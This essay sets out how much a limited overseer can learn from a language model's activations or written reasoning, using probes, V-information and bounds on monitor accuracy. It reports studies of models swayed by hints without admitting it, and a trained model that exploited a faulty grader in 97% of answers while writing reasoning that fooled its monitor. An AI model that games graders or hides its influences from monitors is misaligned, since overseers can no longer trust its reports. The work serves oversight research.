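# Computational limits on what a bounded overseer can extract from a model's internals

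## Background: reading a network's activations with limited means

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and whoever runs the network can record all of them. AI safety researchers hope to use these records for oversight, such as learning whether a language model is deceiving its user or obeying an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. Recording the activations is easy, but decoding them takes computation, labelled examples and skill, which are limited for every overseer. Information theory, complexity theory and experiments can all be used to study how much an overseer can learn within these limits.

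Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, gave four language models stories of the kind people post online to ask whether they behaved badly. The models had two possible answers, and the user hinted at one of them. If a model's answer agrees with the hint, did the hint sway it, or would the model have given that answer anyway?

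The researchers can tell, because they run the model twice. Write r for the answer with the hint, r₀ for the answer without it, and t for the answer the hint favours. The label is then

y = 1 if r₀ ≠ t and r = t, and y = 0 otherwise.

The experiments drop every case in which the model did not follow the hint, so all the remaining answers look alike from outside. An overseer of a model in ordinary use rarely has a second run without the hint to compare with, because nobody has marked which words in the prompt are the hint and should be deleted. This overseer may have the transcript and all the activations.

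How much an overseer can learn from a model's activations depends on how it decodes them. Oldfield and colleagues asked one of the models, Qwen3-14B, whether its answer would have changed without the hint. Its replies separated swayed answers from unswayed ones with a score of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the same model on labelled examples. The add-on, which reads the stored computations of the original conversation, scored 0.96, even though the original computation had not changed.

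### Activations, probes and scores

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. A layer is one round of processing that updates these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the update as a sum:

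new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. In a model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, a thousand-token transcript produces about 147 million activations, counting one vector per token per layer.

A monitor is the program an overseer uses to flag a property of a model's behaviour, from text, from activations or from both. The simplest monitors of activations are probes: classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from the activations while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations h and squashes it into a probability,

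p = σ(w·h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also used probes with one hidden layer, which compute

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)).

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, g replaces every negative number with zero, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The hidden layer lets the probe compute new quantities before it weighs them.

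A probe can memorise its training examples, so only its performance on fresh test data counts. Oldfield and colleagues use 80 per cent of their examples for training, 10 per cent for choosing among versions of a monitor and 10 per cent for the final test. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) study the same kind of swayed answer in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They also keep every hinted version of a question on the same side of the split, because otherwise a probe might just memorise that the model's answer to that question varies.

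Work in this field often uses two scores, log loss and AUROC. Log loss penalizes a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9, and 6.6 bits for 0.01. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case (here, a swayed answer) above a random negative one. It depends only on how the detector ranks cases, so a probe that gave every swayed answer 0.51 and every other answer 0.49 would have a perfect AUROC. Its log loss would be 0.97 bits, barely better than the 1 bit it would get by giving every answer 0.5.

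A toy example shows why the choice of probe matters. Suppose two activations, a and b, each encode one of two answers as +1 or −1. Activation a encodes the answer the hint suggests, and b encodes the answer the model favoured before the hint affected it. If the model ends up agreeing with the hint, the hint swayed it exactly when a and b differ. If all four combinations of a and b are equally common, a linear probe on them detects this no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a log loss of at least 1 bit. A probe with a hidden layer of two units, g(a − b) and g(b − a), can detect it perfectly, because their sum is 0 when a and b agree and 2 when they differ.

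### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at anything else. For a label Y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

If hints sway half of the answers, H(Y) is 1 bit. If they sway one in ten, it is 0.47 bits, since a bet on "not swayed" is usually right. Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when an observer learns a second variable, here the activations A:

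I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

Suppose hints sway half of a model's answers, and a single activation is high for 90% of the swayed answers and 10% of the rest. Without seeing the activation, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a hint swayed a given answer. Knowing whether the activation is high or low reduces this to 0.47 bits on average, so the activation provides 0.53 bits of information.

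This is a quantity for an observer who makes the best possible use of A, however much computation that takes. Real probes give only a floor under it. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out, a probe's expected log loss can never be lower than H(Y | A), so

I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's expected log loss).

The two sides differ by the distance, in bits, between the probe's probabilities and the best probabilities obtainable from A. The probe's score is not enough to determine this difference.

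The data processing inequality puts a ceiling on the other side. In words: processing a signal cannot add information about anything the signal came from. In symbols, if A depends on Y only through S, then

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; S).

A network computes its activations from its input text, so the activations cannot contain more information about any property than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues show that the activations contain just as much information as the text if the network never gives two different inputs the same activations, which they consider a mild assumption. This is because someone could then, in principle, run the computation backwards and recover the text.

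For oversight this is an awkward result. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments the model always picks its likeliest next token, so the hinted prompt fixes both what the model answers and what it would have answered with the hint removed. An observer with unlimited computation and full knowledge of the network could work out the label from the prompt alone, by simulating both runs. To that observer the activations are worth nothing extra. They are worth something to everybody else because the network has already done part of the work, and mutual information has no way of expressing work. (Usable information, a measure relative to a restricted set of predictors, does.)

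Some of Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show how far a real probe can fall short. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the activations of BERT, a language model that takes the whole sentence into account, and from fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. Under the same assumption, a BERT vector determines which word it stands for, and hence that word's fastText vector, so by the data processing inequality it must hold at least as much information about the part of speech. Yet in Turkish the probe did worse with BERT, with a log loss of 0.36 bits compared with 0.23 for fastText. They attribute this to the probe, which had to learn from a finite training set (about 38,000 words in Turkish), even though they trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the best.

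### Four questions about the same numbers

People who say that a property is "in the activations" may be answering any of these:

- Is the information present at all?
- Can a given observer decode it?
- Does the model use it?
- Could the observer have got it from the text?

Mutual information measures whether a network's activations contain information about a given property, and this is rarely in doubt. If different texts produce different activations, the activations determine everything that the text determines. An untrained network with random weights can meet this condition.

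Whether an observer can decode information from a network's activations depends on the observer. Mirtaheri and Belkin studied cases where Qwen-3-8B received a hint naming an answer but never mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. They trained probes to recover the named answer from the model's activations at successive points in that reasoning. On one set of multiple-choice questions, probes at layer 20 were right 99 per cent of the time at the start and 95 per cent near the end, but their accuracy fell towards chance (25 per cent) in the middle. The hint stayed in the model's context throughout. Accuracy alone does not show whether the activations at those middle tokens held no trace of the hint or held it in a form these probes could not read.

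Information can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hint with high accuracy even when the model's answer did not follow it, so recovering a hint does not prove that it changed the answer. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it as well as about the streets, but its owner uses only the street information to get around. Barez and colleagues warn that a network's activations can likewise hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

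An overseer can sometimes tell from the written reasoning alone that a hint has swayed a model's answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained a small language model to rely on hints and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. On mathematics problems, the answer contradicted the last computed step in 79 per cent of swayed cases and 4 per cent of the others, and a careful reader can catch this contradiction. On common-sense questions, they used a looser test, which counted cases where the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. This happened in 26 per cent of swayed cases and 7 per cent of the others. On these questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for whatever the hint favoured.

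Mirtaheri and Belkin give an example of the harder sort. Qwen-3-8B answered A to a science question, switched to B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct, and argued for B without mentioning the tag. A second language model, GPT-5-nano, read the argument and passed it as unmotivated; a probe on the activations flagged it. (The contest was not quite even, since the probe had trained on labelled examples and GPT-5-nano had only instructions.)

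### Two opposite errors

An overseer who conflates these questions can make two kinds of error. The first is to miss information because the reader is too weak to extract it. In the toy example, the two activations together show whether the network was swayed, but the linear probe finds nothing, so an overseer who trusts it will conclude that the network holds no sign of having been swayed. The effect is milder in practice. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared linear probes with a more flexible kind and found that the flexible probes mostly did better, especially at predicting a swayed answer before the model had written any reasoning. Linear probes sometimes did better, as with Llama-3.1-8B after its reasoning was complete.

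A strong reader makes the reverse mistake of computing the answer itself and attributing it to the model. In the toy example, the hidden-layer probe succeeds by comparing a with b, but nothing in the example implies that the model ever compares them. The model may encode both facts without encoding anywhere that they conflict. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that if the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of them. When such a probe scores well, they ask, do the activations encode the property, or "has the probe just learned the task?"

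Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the activations a false dichotomy. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, they argue, there is no difference between the two, and the best probe is always the most accurate one, however complex. Their argument is sound for mutual information, but mutual information does not distinguish activations from text or, if different inputs produce different activations, a trained network from a random one. They conclude that the field should work out a rigorous notion of "ease of extraction" instead.

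The strong reader's error may matter little if the overseer only wants an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected a model's hidden harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, and they accept such probes as useful detectors that explain nothing about the mechanism. The error matters more when someone concludes that the model itself registers being swayed, or plans to suppress the behaviour by editing the activations the probe relied on.

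### What different kinds of evidence can show

Definitions and theorems can establish what every observer within a stated limit can or cannot do, including observers nobody has built, but only under assumptions that real networks may not meet. Probing experiments measure what one family of probes can decode from one network, given one training dataset. A high score alone doesn't rule out that a powerful probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations, so researchers add checks such as control tasks, in which they train the probe on random labels that it can only memorise.

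To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A change in the output shows that the altered activations mattered, but no change may only mean, as Barez and colleagues note, that the network also keeps the same information somewhere else. Tests of monitors measure how many bad cases an overseer catches with a given program and a given kind of access. They are also the natural place to check whether a monitor that reads only the text would have caught as many. However, a monitor can pass such a test without anyone knowing what it responds to.

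## Theory: information measured relative to a limited observer

Mutual information assumes an observer who makes the best possible use of the activations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces that observer with one who must pick a predictor from a fixed set, and keeps the rest of Shannon's definition.

### The definition

The predictive family, V, is the set of allowed predictors. Each member f takes the activations A and returns a probability for every possible value of the label Y. It must also return probabilities when it gets no input, written ∅. V could be all linear probes, or all networks with one hidden layer.

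The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss the family can reach without input, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can reach with the activations:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | A) = inf E[−log₂ f[A](Y)]

E is the average over cases, and inf (for infimum) is the lowest value that members of V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

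I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A).

If guessing without the activations has a loss of 1 bit per case and the best linear probe reduces this to 0.6 bits, the activations hold 0.4 bits of information per case that linear probes can use.

Xu and colleagues require a predictive family V to satisfy "optional ignorance," meaning that the observer can always ignore what it sees. If any member of V ever outputs some distribution P, then V must also contain a member that outputs P whatever the activations are, and also when there is no input.

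Without this condition, the definition can give absurd results, such as negative information, or positive information from activations that the predictor doesn't use. Suppose V contains only one predictor, which gives a 0.9 probability that a hint swayed the answer when some activation is high, 0.1 when it is low, and 0.5 without input. If the activation is unrelated to the label and hints sway half the answers, the predictor's average loss is 1.74 bits with the activation and 1 bit without it, so the activation would hold −0.74 bits of information. Now suppose hints sway one answer in ten, and the only predictor gives a probability of 0.1 whenever it receives activations, whatever their values, and 0.5 when it doesn't. Its average loss falls from 1 bit without activations to 0.47 bits with them, so they would seem to hold 0.53 bits.

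Optional ignorance ensures that V-information is never negative, and that it is exactly zero when the activations are independent of the label. To prove the first result, let P be the best prediction without input. V also has a member that outputs P for all activations, so the best predictor with activations does at least as well. For the second, any distribution a member outputs on seeing independent activations was also available without input, where its average loss is at least H_V(Y), so seeing the activations can't reduce the loss. Linear probes satisfy optional ignorance because training can set all their weights to zero and keep only the constant term.

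### Two familiar special cases

If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. For any particular activations, the expected loss of f is the entropy that remains in Y plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and f's, which is never negative. V then includes a function that outputs the true probabilities everywhere, which makes the divergence zero. So H_V(Y | A) = H(Y | A), and in the same way H_V(Y) = H(Y).

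A much smaller family gives a statistic that anyone who has run a regression will know. Let Y be a number, and let each member of V predict it with a bell curve of variance ½, centred on a linear function of the activations plus a constant. Without input, the centre is just a constant. The log loss in nats (units of natural logarithms; 1 nat is 1.44 bits) is then

(y − centre)² + ½ ln π,

so minimising it is the same as least-squares regression. Without input the best centre is the mean, and the average squared error is the variance of Y. With the activations, it is whatever variance the regression fails to explain. The constant ½ ln π cancels, and

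I_V(A → Y) = R² · Var(Y),

where R² is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains.

### Computation can create usable information

Xu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. If the messages use RSA encryption with a known public key, someone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted text M has just as much mutual information with the opponent's plans Y as the plain text does. For a person, or for any ordinary language-processing program, the encrypted text is nearly worthless. If V contains such programs and d is the decryption algorithm,

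I_V(d(M) → Y) > I_V(M → Y) ≈ 0.

V-information violates the data processing inequality. The inequality holds for mutual information because an observer with unlimited computation can do any processing itself, so processing the data beforehand gives it no more information. But if an observer restricted to V cannot decrypt the data, decrypting it beforehand gives that observer more usable information.

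A network's layers can help a probe in the same way. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept Pimentel and colleagues' argument that activations can't have more mutual information with a property than the text does, but conclude that probes shouldn't estimate mutual information. Replacing each sentence with an arbitrary serial number would preserve all of its mutual information with any property, though BERT's activations are obviously more useful. In their view, the network's computation makes some properties easier to predict, and V-information measures the result in bits.

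V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but as far as anyone knows, factoring the product is very hard. If V contains everything a computer can calculate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the primes hold far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

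In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show how much an observer with limited running time can miss. Among programs that run within the time limit, they look for the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. They call the second part the time-bounded entropy. They apply this definition to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell from random. If a generator stretches k bits to n bits, its output has a Shannon entropy of k. They prove that its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers exceeds n − 2 − nε, where ε is the negligible advantage that such a test can have. For example, a million bits made from a 256-bit seed have roughly 256 bits of entropy for an unlimited observer and about a million for an efficient one.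 The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture. It covers every efficient observer at once, whereas a low V-information for linear probes does not rule out that other probes could extract more.

### A worked example: exclusive-or

In a variant of the toy example of the swayed answer, the activations a and b are independent fair bits. The property Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

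Two of the four equally likely combinations of a and b give Y = 1, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Together, a and b determine Y, so H(Y | a, b) = 0, and the mutual information between Y and the pair (a, b) is 1 bit.

Now let V be the linear probes p = σ(z), with score z = w₁a + w₂b + c. Without input, the best guess is 0.5, which costs 1 bit. With a and b, the scores in the four cases are:

| a | b | Y | score z |
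|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |

The two cases with Y = 1 have an average score of m = c + (w₁ + w₂)/2. The two cases with Y = 0 have the same average score, and this is what defeats the probe. The loss is log₂(1 + e^(−z)) when Y = 1 and log₂(1 + e^z) when Y = 0. Both are convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards, so the average loss over two cases is at least the loss at their average score. The average over all four cases is therefore at least

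½ [log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + log₂(1 + e^m)],

which is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. No choice of weights beats the blind guess. So H_V(Y | a, b) = 1, and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0.

Next, add the product ab to the activations as a third coordinate, and keep the probes linear. Since Y = a + b − 2ab in all four cases, a probe can use the score

z = s(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1),

which is s when Y = 1 and −s when Y = 0. The loss is then log₂(1 + e^(−s)) in every case, or about 0.01 bits at s = 5 and less than 0.0001 bits at s = 10. No single probe gets to zero, but the infimum is zero, so the V-information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because a and b already determined ab.

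One multiplication makes 1 bit usable to linear probes. If a later layer of the network computes ab, a linear probe that reads that layer along with a and b will find the property. If no layer does, a probe with a hidden layer can still do an equivalent computation itself, and then a and b alone hold 1 bit relative to this richer family of probes. Both statements about V-information are correct, so the overseer has to compare probe families to learn whether the network or the probe did the computation.

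The example also shows that a probe can beat chance accuracy even when V-information is zero. The linear probe with w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1 classifies three of the four combinations correctly. But it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the wrong answer when both bits are 1, and its average loss is 1.44 bits. An overseer who checks only accuracy would conclude that linear probes can extract some information here.

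The V-information also depends on the noise model. If the linear family predicts Gaussians with variance ½, the V-information is again 0 without the product. With the product, R² is 1 and a balanced 0/1 label has variance ¼, so the V-information is 0.25 nats. Coding the label as −1 and 1 instead raises it to 1 nat.

### A larger family need not report more information

Adding predictors to a family can't raise its V-entropy or its conditional V-entropy, because each is an infimum over the predictors in the family. V-information is the V-entropy minus the conditional V-entropy, so adding predictors can raise or lower it.

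Suppose hints sway one answer in ten and a single activation reveals perfectly which ones. Let V contain a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 to an answer having been swayed, depending on the activation, plus the two constant predictors that optional ignorance then requires. With the activation, the loss is 0.01 bits. Without it, the better constant is 0.01, which gives a loss of 0.68 bits because it is badly wrong about the swayed answers. The V-information is therefore 0.66 bits. Adding a constant predictor that outputs 0.1, the true base rate, to V lowers the loss without input to 0.47 bits. The loss with the activation doesn't change, so the V-information drops to 0.45 bits.

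The mutual information here is 0.47 bits, which is less than the V-information measured with the small family. This is possible because V-information is not, in general, a lower or an upper bound on mutual information (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023, *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*).

This problem disappears when every family under comparison can express the label's base rate. Then H_V(Y) is the ordinary entropy for all of them, V-information can't exceed mutual information, and enlarging V never lowers V-information. A probe with a trainable constant meets this condition. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) conclude in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that measuring a dataset's difficulty doesn't require simple families. This conclusion doesn't apply to reading a network, where a linear probe's success is interesting because the probe can do so little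 computation itself.

### How much data an estimate needs

An overseer has a finite set of examples, so the natural estimate replaces both averages in the definition by averages over N examples and uses the best member of V on those examples. Xu and colleagues bound the error of this estimate, Î_V. If the natural logarithm of every probability that V can output lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

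|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4 R_N(G) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

Here G is the set of functions ln f[A](Y), one for each f in V, and R_N(G) is its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can match pure noise. Toss a coin for each example and write σᵢ = +1 or −1 for the result. Find the function in G whose values line up best with the tosses, and average over tosses and datasets:

R_N(G) = E[ sup |(1/N) Σ σᵢ g(Aᵢ, Yᵢ)| ],

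where sup is the highest value that any g in G can reach or approach. A single function with values of +1 and −1 scores about 0.008 with 10,000 examples, because its lucky matches mostly cancel. A family that can produce any pattern of +1 and −1 scores 1 however many examples there are, and the bound is then useless.

For linear predictors with bell curves of variance 1, Xu and colleagues work the bound out in full. If the activation vectors have length at most k_x, the labels at most k_y, and the weights a norm of at most 1, the error is at most

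(M / √(4N)) · (1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))), with M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π.

If both lengths are 1, N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, then M is 5.84, the first factor is 0.029 and the second is 10.8, so the bound is 0.315 nats with 90 per cent confidence. The proof leads to a 4 where the published formula has a 1, which raises the bound to 0.40 nats. Under the same assumptions the V-information can't be more than 0.5 nats, so 10,000 examples guarantee very little. The bound shrinks with the square root of N, so reducing it to about 0.03 nats takes a million examples.

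Real errors are often much smaller than this worst case. In one simulation, Xu and colleagues used V-information to work out which variables in a synthetic dataset were directly connected. Using a family with Gaussian noise, they recovered the right structure from only about 100 samples. But that task only requires ranking the connections, which is easier than measuring each one in bits.

The limit B restricts the probes that overseers use, because a linear probe with large enough weights can give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero. To get the guarantee, an overseer has to cap the probe's confidence. In the exclusive-or example, keeping every score between −5 and 5 gives a B of about 5 nats and loses only 0.01 bits.

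For families that can express the base rate, the shortfall of an estimate from the mutual information I splits into two parts:

I − Î_V = (I − I_V) + (I_V − Î_V).

The first bracket is the information that the family V fails to capture even with unlimited data. It shrinks or stays the same as V gets richer. The second is sampling error, and its bound grows with V because a richer family can fit more noise. For linear probes on the exclusive-or, the first bracket is the full bit, and more data won't reduce it. Adding a hidden layer brings it to zero but lets the probe fit more of the noise in the sample.

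To estimate V-information, Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model with the inputs and another with blank inputs, then compare their losses on held-out examples. They did this for four language models on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After ten passes through the training data, the estimated V-information was at its lowest for all four, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models now gave many correct labels a lower probability than before, but still a higher one than the wrong labels.

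V-information doesn't depend on how many examples the observer has. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, see this as a flaw, because how easy a property is to extract depends partly on how many examples it takes. They instead measure the information available to an agent that starts with a prior belief and has learned from N examples. Under certain technical conditions, this measure approaches V-information as N grows, but it can also be negative. When the agent had very few examples, it overfitted and predicted worse with BERT's activations than without them.

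### Conditional and pointwise versions

An overseer usually has something to go on already, such as the transcript. Hewitt and colleagues define conditional V-information for this situation. If C is what the observer already has,

I_V(A → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, A).

To estimate it, they train one probe on C padded with zeros and another on C together with the activations, and subtract the losses. The older method trained separate probes on C and on the activations and compared them, so the activations scored worse for lacking information that C already supplied. They tested both methods on RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers, by predicting parts of speech. C was the fixed vector that the model assigns to each word before it processes the context. By the older method, the later layers seem to lose information: the advantage over C falls from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175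 at layer 12. By the conditional method, it falls only from 0.226 to 0.219 bits. The later layers had mostly lost information that the word's own vector already provided.

With several inputs, optional ignorance must hold for each one separately. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a network with a random, frozen first layer does not meet this condition, because that layer mixes the inputs and the later layers can't ignore one without ignoring the others.

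Conditioning can also reveal information that neither input provides alone. In the exclusive-or example, b alone gives even an unlimited observer no information about Y, but it gives 1 bit once that observer knows a. A linear probe gets no information about Y from b, whether or not it also has a.

The same tools can show that a good score comes from a crude cue. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, applied them to tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. For a small language model, the full tweets held 0.649 bits of usable information about the label. The offensive words alone held 0.563 bits, so a monitor could do nearly as well by looking only for those words.

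Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version for single cases, pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y),

where g′ is the best member of V with input and g the best without. Averaging it over all cases gives the V-information. If hints sway one answer in ten and the probe gives a swayed answer a probability of 0.6, that case scores log₂(0.6/0.1) = 2.6 bits. If the probe gives it 0.02, it scores −2.3 bits, meaning that the observer would have done better to ignore the activations. A negative score doesn't always mean a wrong answer, though. An unswayed answer to which the probe gives 0.7 scores −0.36 bits, since the base rate alone would have given it 0.9.

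Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a dataset of grammatical judgements had the wrong label. An overseer could likewise use pointwise scores to audit labelled examples of a model's behaviour. The scores don't help with new, unlabelled cases, because the formula needs the true label.

### What the framework leaves open

The analyst chooses V, and the framework doesn't determine which choice is right. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property, and deliberately don't argue for any one family. The choice can determine whether a property appears to be extractable. Xu and colleagues trained networks to turn records about people into features that hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a particular family of neural networks. On three datasets, the features generally hid the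 attribute from that family, but other families of neural networks extracted more information about it. An overseer who finds that one kind of probe can't read a property therefore has little evidence about whether another kind can.

Usable information can also differ between observers in practice. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed Etsy product listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. For a fine-tuned language model, the listings' usable information about whether an AI agent would select the product rose by 0.143 bits, over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase. In a separate study with people, usable information about human choices changed little or not at all.

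The definition also uses the best predictor in V, whether or not training finds it. Frey and Ethayarajh note that training isn't guaranteed to find it for families as large as language models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems, each with a fixed predictor, that hold the same internal state. The state carries 1 bit of V-information about a yes-or-no target, which is the maximum. One system uses the state correctly and never errs, while the other uses it badly and does no better than chance. The V-information is the same for both because it doesn't depend on the predictor each system runs. It also includes no penalty for finding or specifying a complicated predictor, unlike measures based on description length.

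Finally, V-information doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes this limit for probing in general. In the exclusive-or example, a network could compute ab in one layer and give it zero weight in all later ones. Linear probes would still find a full bit in that layer, even though deleting ab would leave the output unchanged.

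## Theorems on weak monitors of strong models

V-information assumes the best predictor in a family, but an overseer has to run one particular monitor, which is often smaller and cheaper to run than the model it watches and makes mistakes. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a monitor can gain by reading a model's written reasoning, and how much accuracy it can lose by reading that reasoning imperfectly. These bounds, like the related theorems below, are upper limits or worst cases and don't predict how a particular monitor will perform.

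### An ideal monitor and an approximate one

In this setting, a model receives a prompt X, writes its reasoning Z and then produces an output O. The overseer wants to know Y, a property of the output that may also depend on the prompt. In one experiment, the model writes code to pass two tests shown in its prompt, and Y is whether the code cheats by handling only those two cases. The monitor sees the prompt and the reasoning but not the code.

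The ideal monitor knows π(O | X, Z), the model's true probability of each output after that reasoning. It also knows g(Y | X, O), the true probability that a given output has the property. It averages over everything the model might produce:

p(Y | X, Z) = Σ π(o | X, Z) g(Y | X, o),

where the sum runs over all outputs o. The approximate monitor has to use substitutes: its own guess q about what the model will produce, and its own judgement v of each output. Its prediction is

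m(Y | X, Z) = Σ q(o | X, Z) v(Y | X, o).

Each monitor answers with the value of Y it considers likeliest, and its accuracy is the probability that this answer is right.

### How much reading can add

Let δ be the accuracy of the ideal monitor minus the accuracy of an equally ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with the mutual information in nats. The gain can't be negative because a monitor that has read the reasoning can still give the answer it would have given without it.

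For the upper bound, take one prompt x and one piece of reasoning z. The monitor that reads both is right with probability max p(y | x, z), and the best guess from the prompt has probability max p(y | x). The difference satisfies

max p(y | x, z) − max p(y | x) ≤ Σ |p(y | x, z) − p(y | x)| ≤ √(2 KL).

The first inequality holds because no single probability can rise by more than the total change in all of them. The second is Pinsker's inequality, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(y | x, z) from p(y | x). The last step averages over prompts and reasoning, and uses the fact that an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. The average divergence is I(Y; Z | X).

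Reading the reasoning adds at most √(I(Y; Z | X)/2) to accuracy, or 5 percentage points if the reasoning carries 0.005 nats about the property. This is half the 10-point bound obtained from the total change in the probabilities. Because probabilities sum to 1, the total increase equals the total decrease, so no single probability can rise by more than half the total change.

The same paper also calculates how much information a target accuracy requires. If the prompt leaves a yes-or-no question at even odds, the reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70 per cent accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90 per cent and 0.919 bits for 99 per cent. The published bound is loose at 0.119 bits (0.082 nats), where it allows an accuracy gain of 41 percentage points although the real maximum is 20.

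The information has to be about the property itself. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output,

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output. All of this information could be in the last term, for example if the reasoning settles which variable names the code will use but gives no sign of whether the code cheats. So even when a model needs its written reasoning to do a task, an overseer may learn nothing from it about the property in question.

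### How much an imperfect monitor can lose

Write ε for the misspecification error, the average divergence of the ideal monitor's probabilities from the approximate monitor's:

ε = E[KL(p(· | X, Z) ‖ m(· | X, Z))].

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that if an approximate monitor's log loss is ε nats higher than the ideal monitor's, its accuracy is at most √(2ε) lower.

Suppose that in some case the ideal monitor answers y* and the approximate one answers ŷ. The loss is p(y*) − p(ŷ). Because the approximate monitor preferred ŷ, m(y*) is no greater than m(ŷ), and so

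p(y*) − p(ŷ) ≤ [p(y*) − m(y*)] + [m(ŷ) − p(ŷ)] ≤ Σ |p(y) − m(y)|.

Pinsker's inequality and the same averaging step finish the proof.

An error of 0.02 nats therefore allows an accuracy loss of up to √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A loss this large occurs if the ideal monitor always assigns cheating a probability of 60 per cent and the approximate monitor always assigns it just under 50. The error is then 0.020 nats. The ideal monitor always outputs "cheating" and is right 60 per cent of the time, while the approximate monitor always outputs "not cheating" and is right 40 per cent of the time.

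When the error is 0.5 nats, the bound allows accuracy to fall by 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. A monitor with that much error can still be perfectly accurate. For example, if the ideal monitor is always certain and the approximate one always gives the correct answer a probability of 61 per cent, the error is 0.5 nats, but the approximate monitor still always ranks the correct answer first.

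Some of the paper's experiments produced very large losses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as correct. They rewarded the model for passing the grader and for reasoning that a monitor, a copy of the same model without this training, judged honest. By the end, the model exploited the fault in 97 per cent of its answers, and the monitor was right 6 per cent of the time. A monitor that ignored the reasoning and always answered "cheating" would have been right about 97 per cent of the time. Reading the reasoning can therefore make a real monitor less accurate, though it can't do this to an ideal one.

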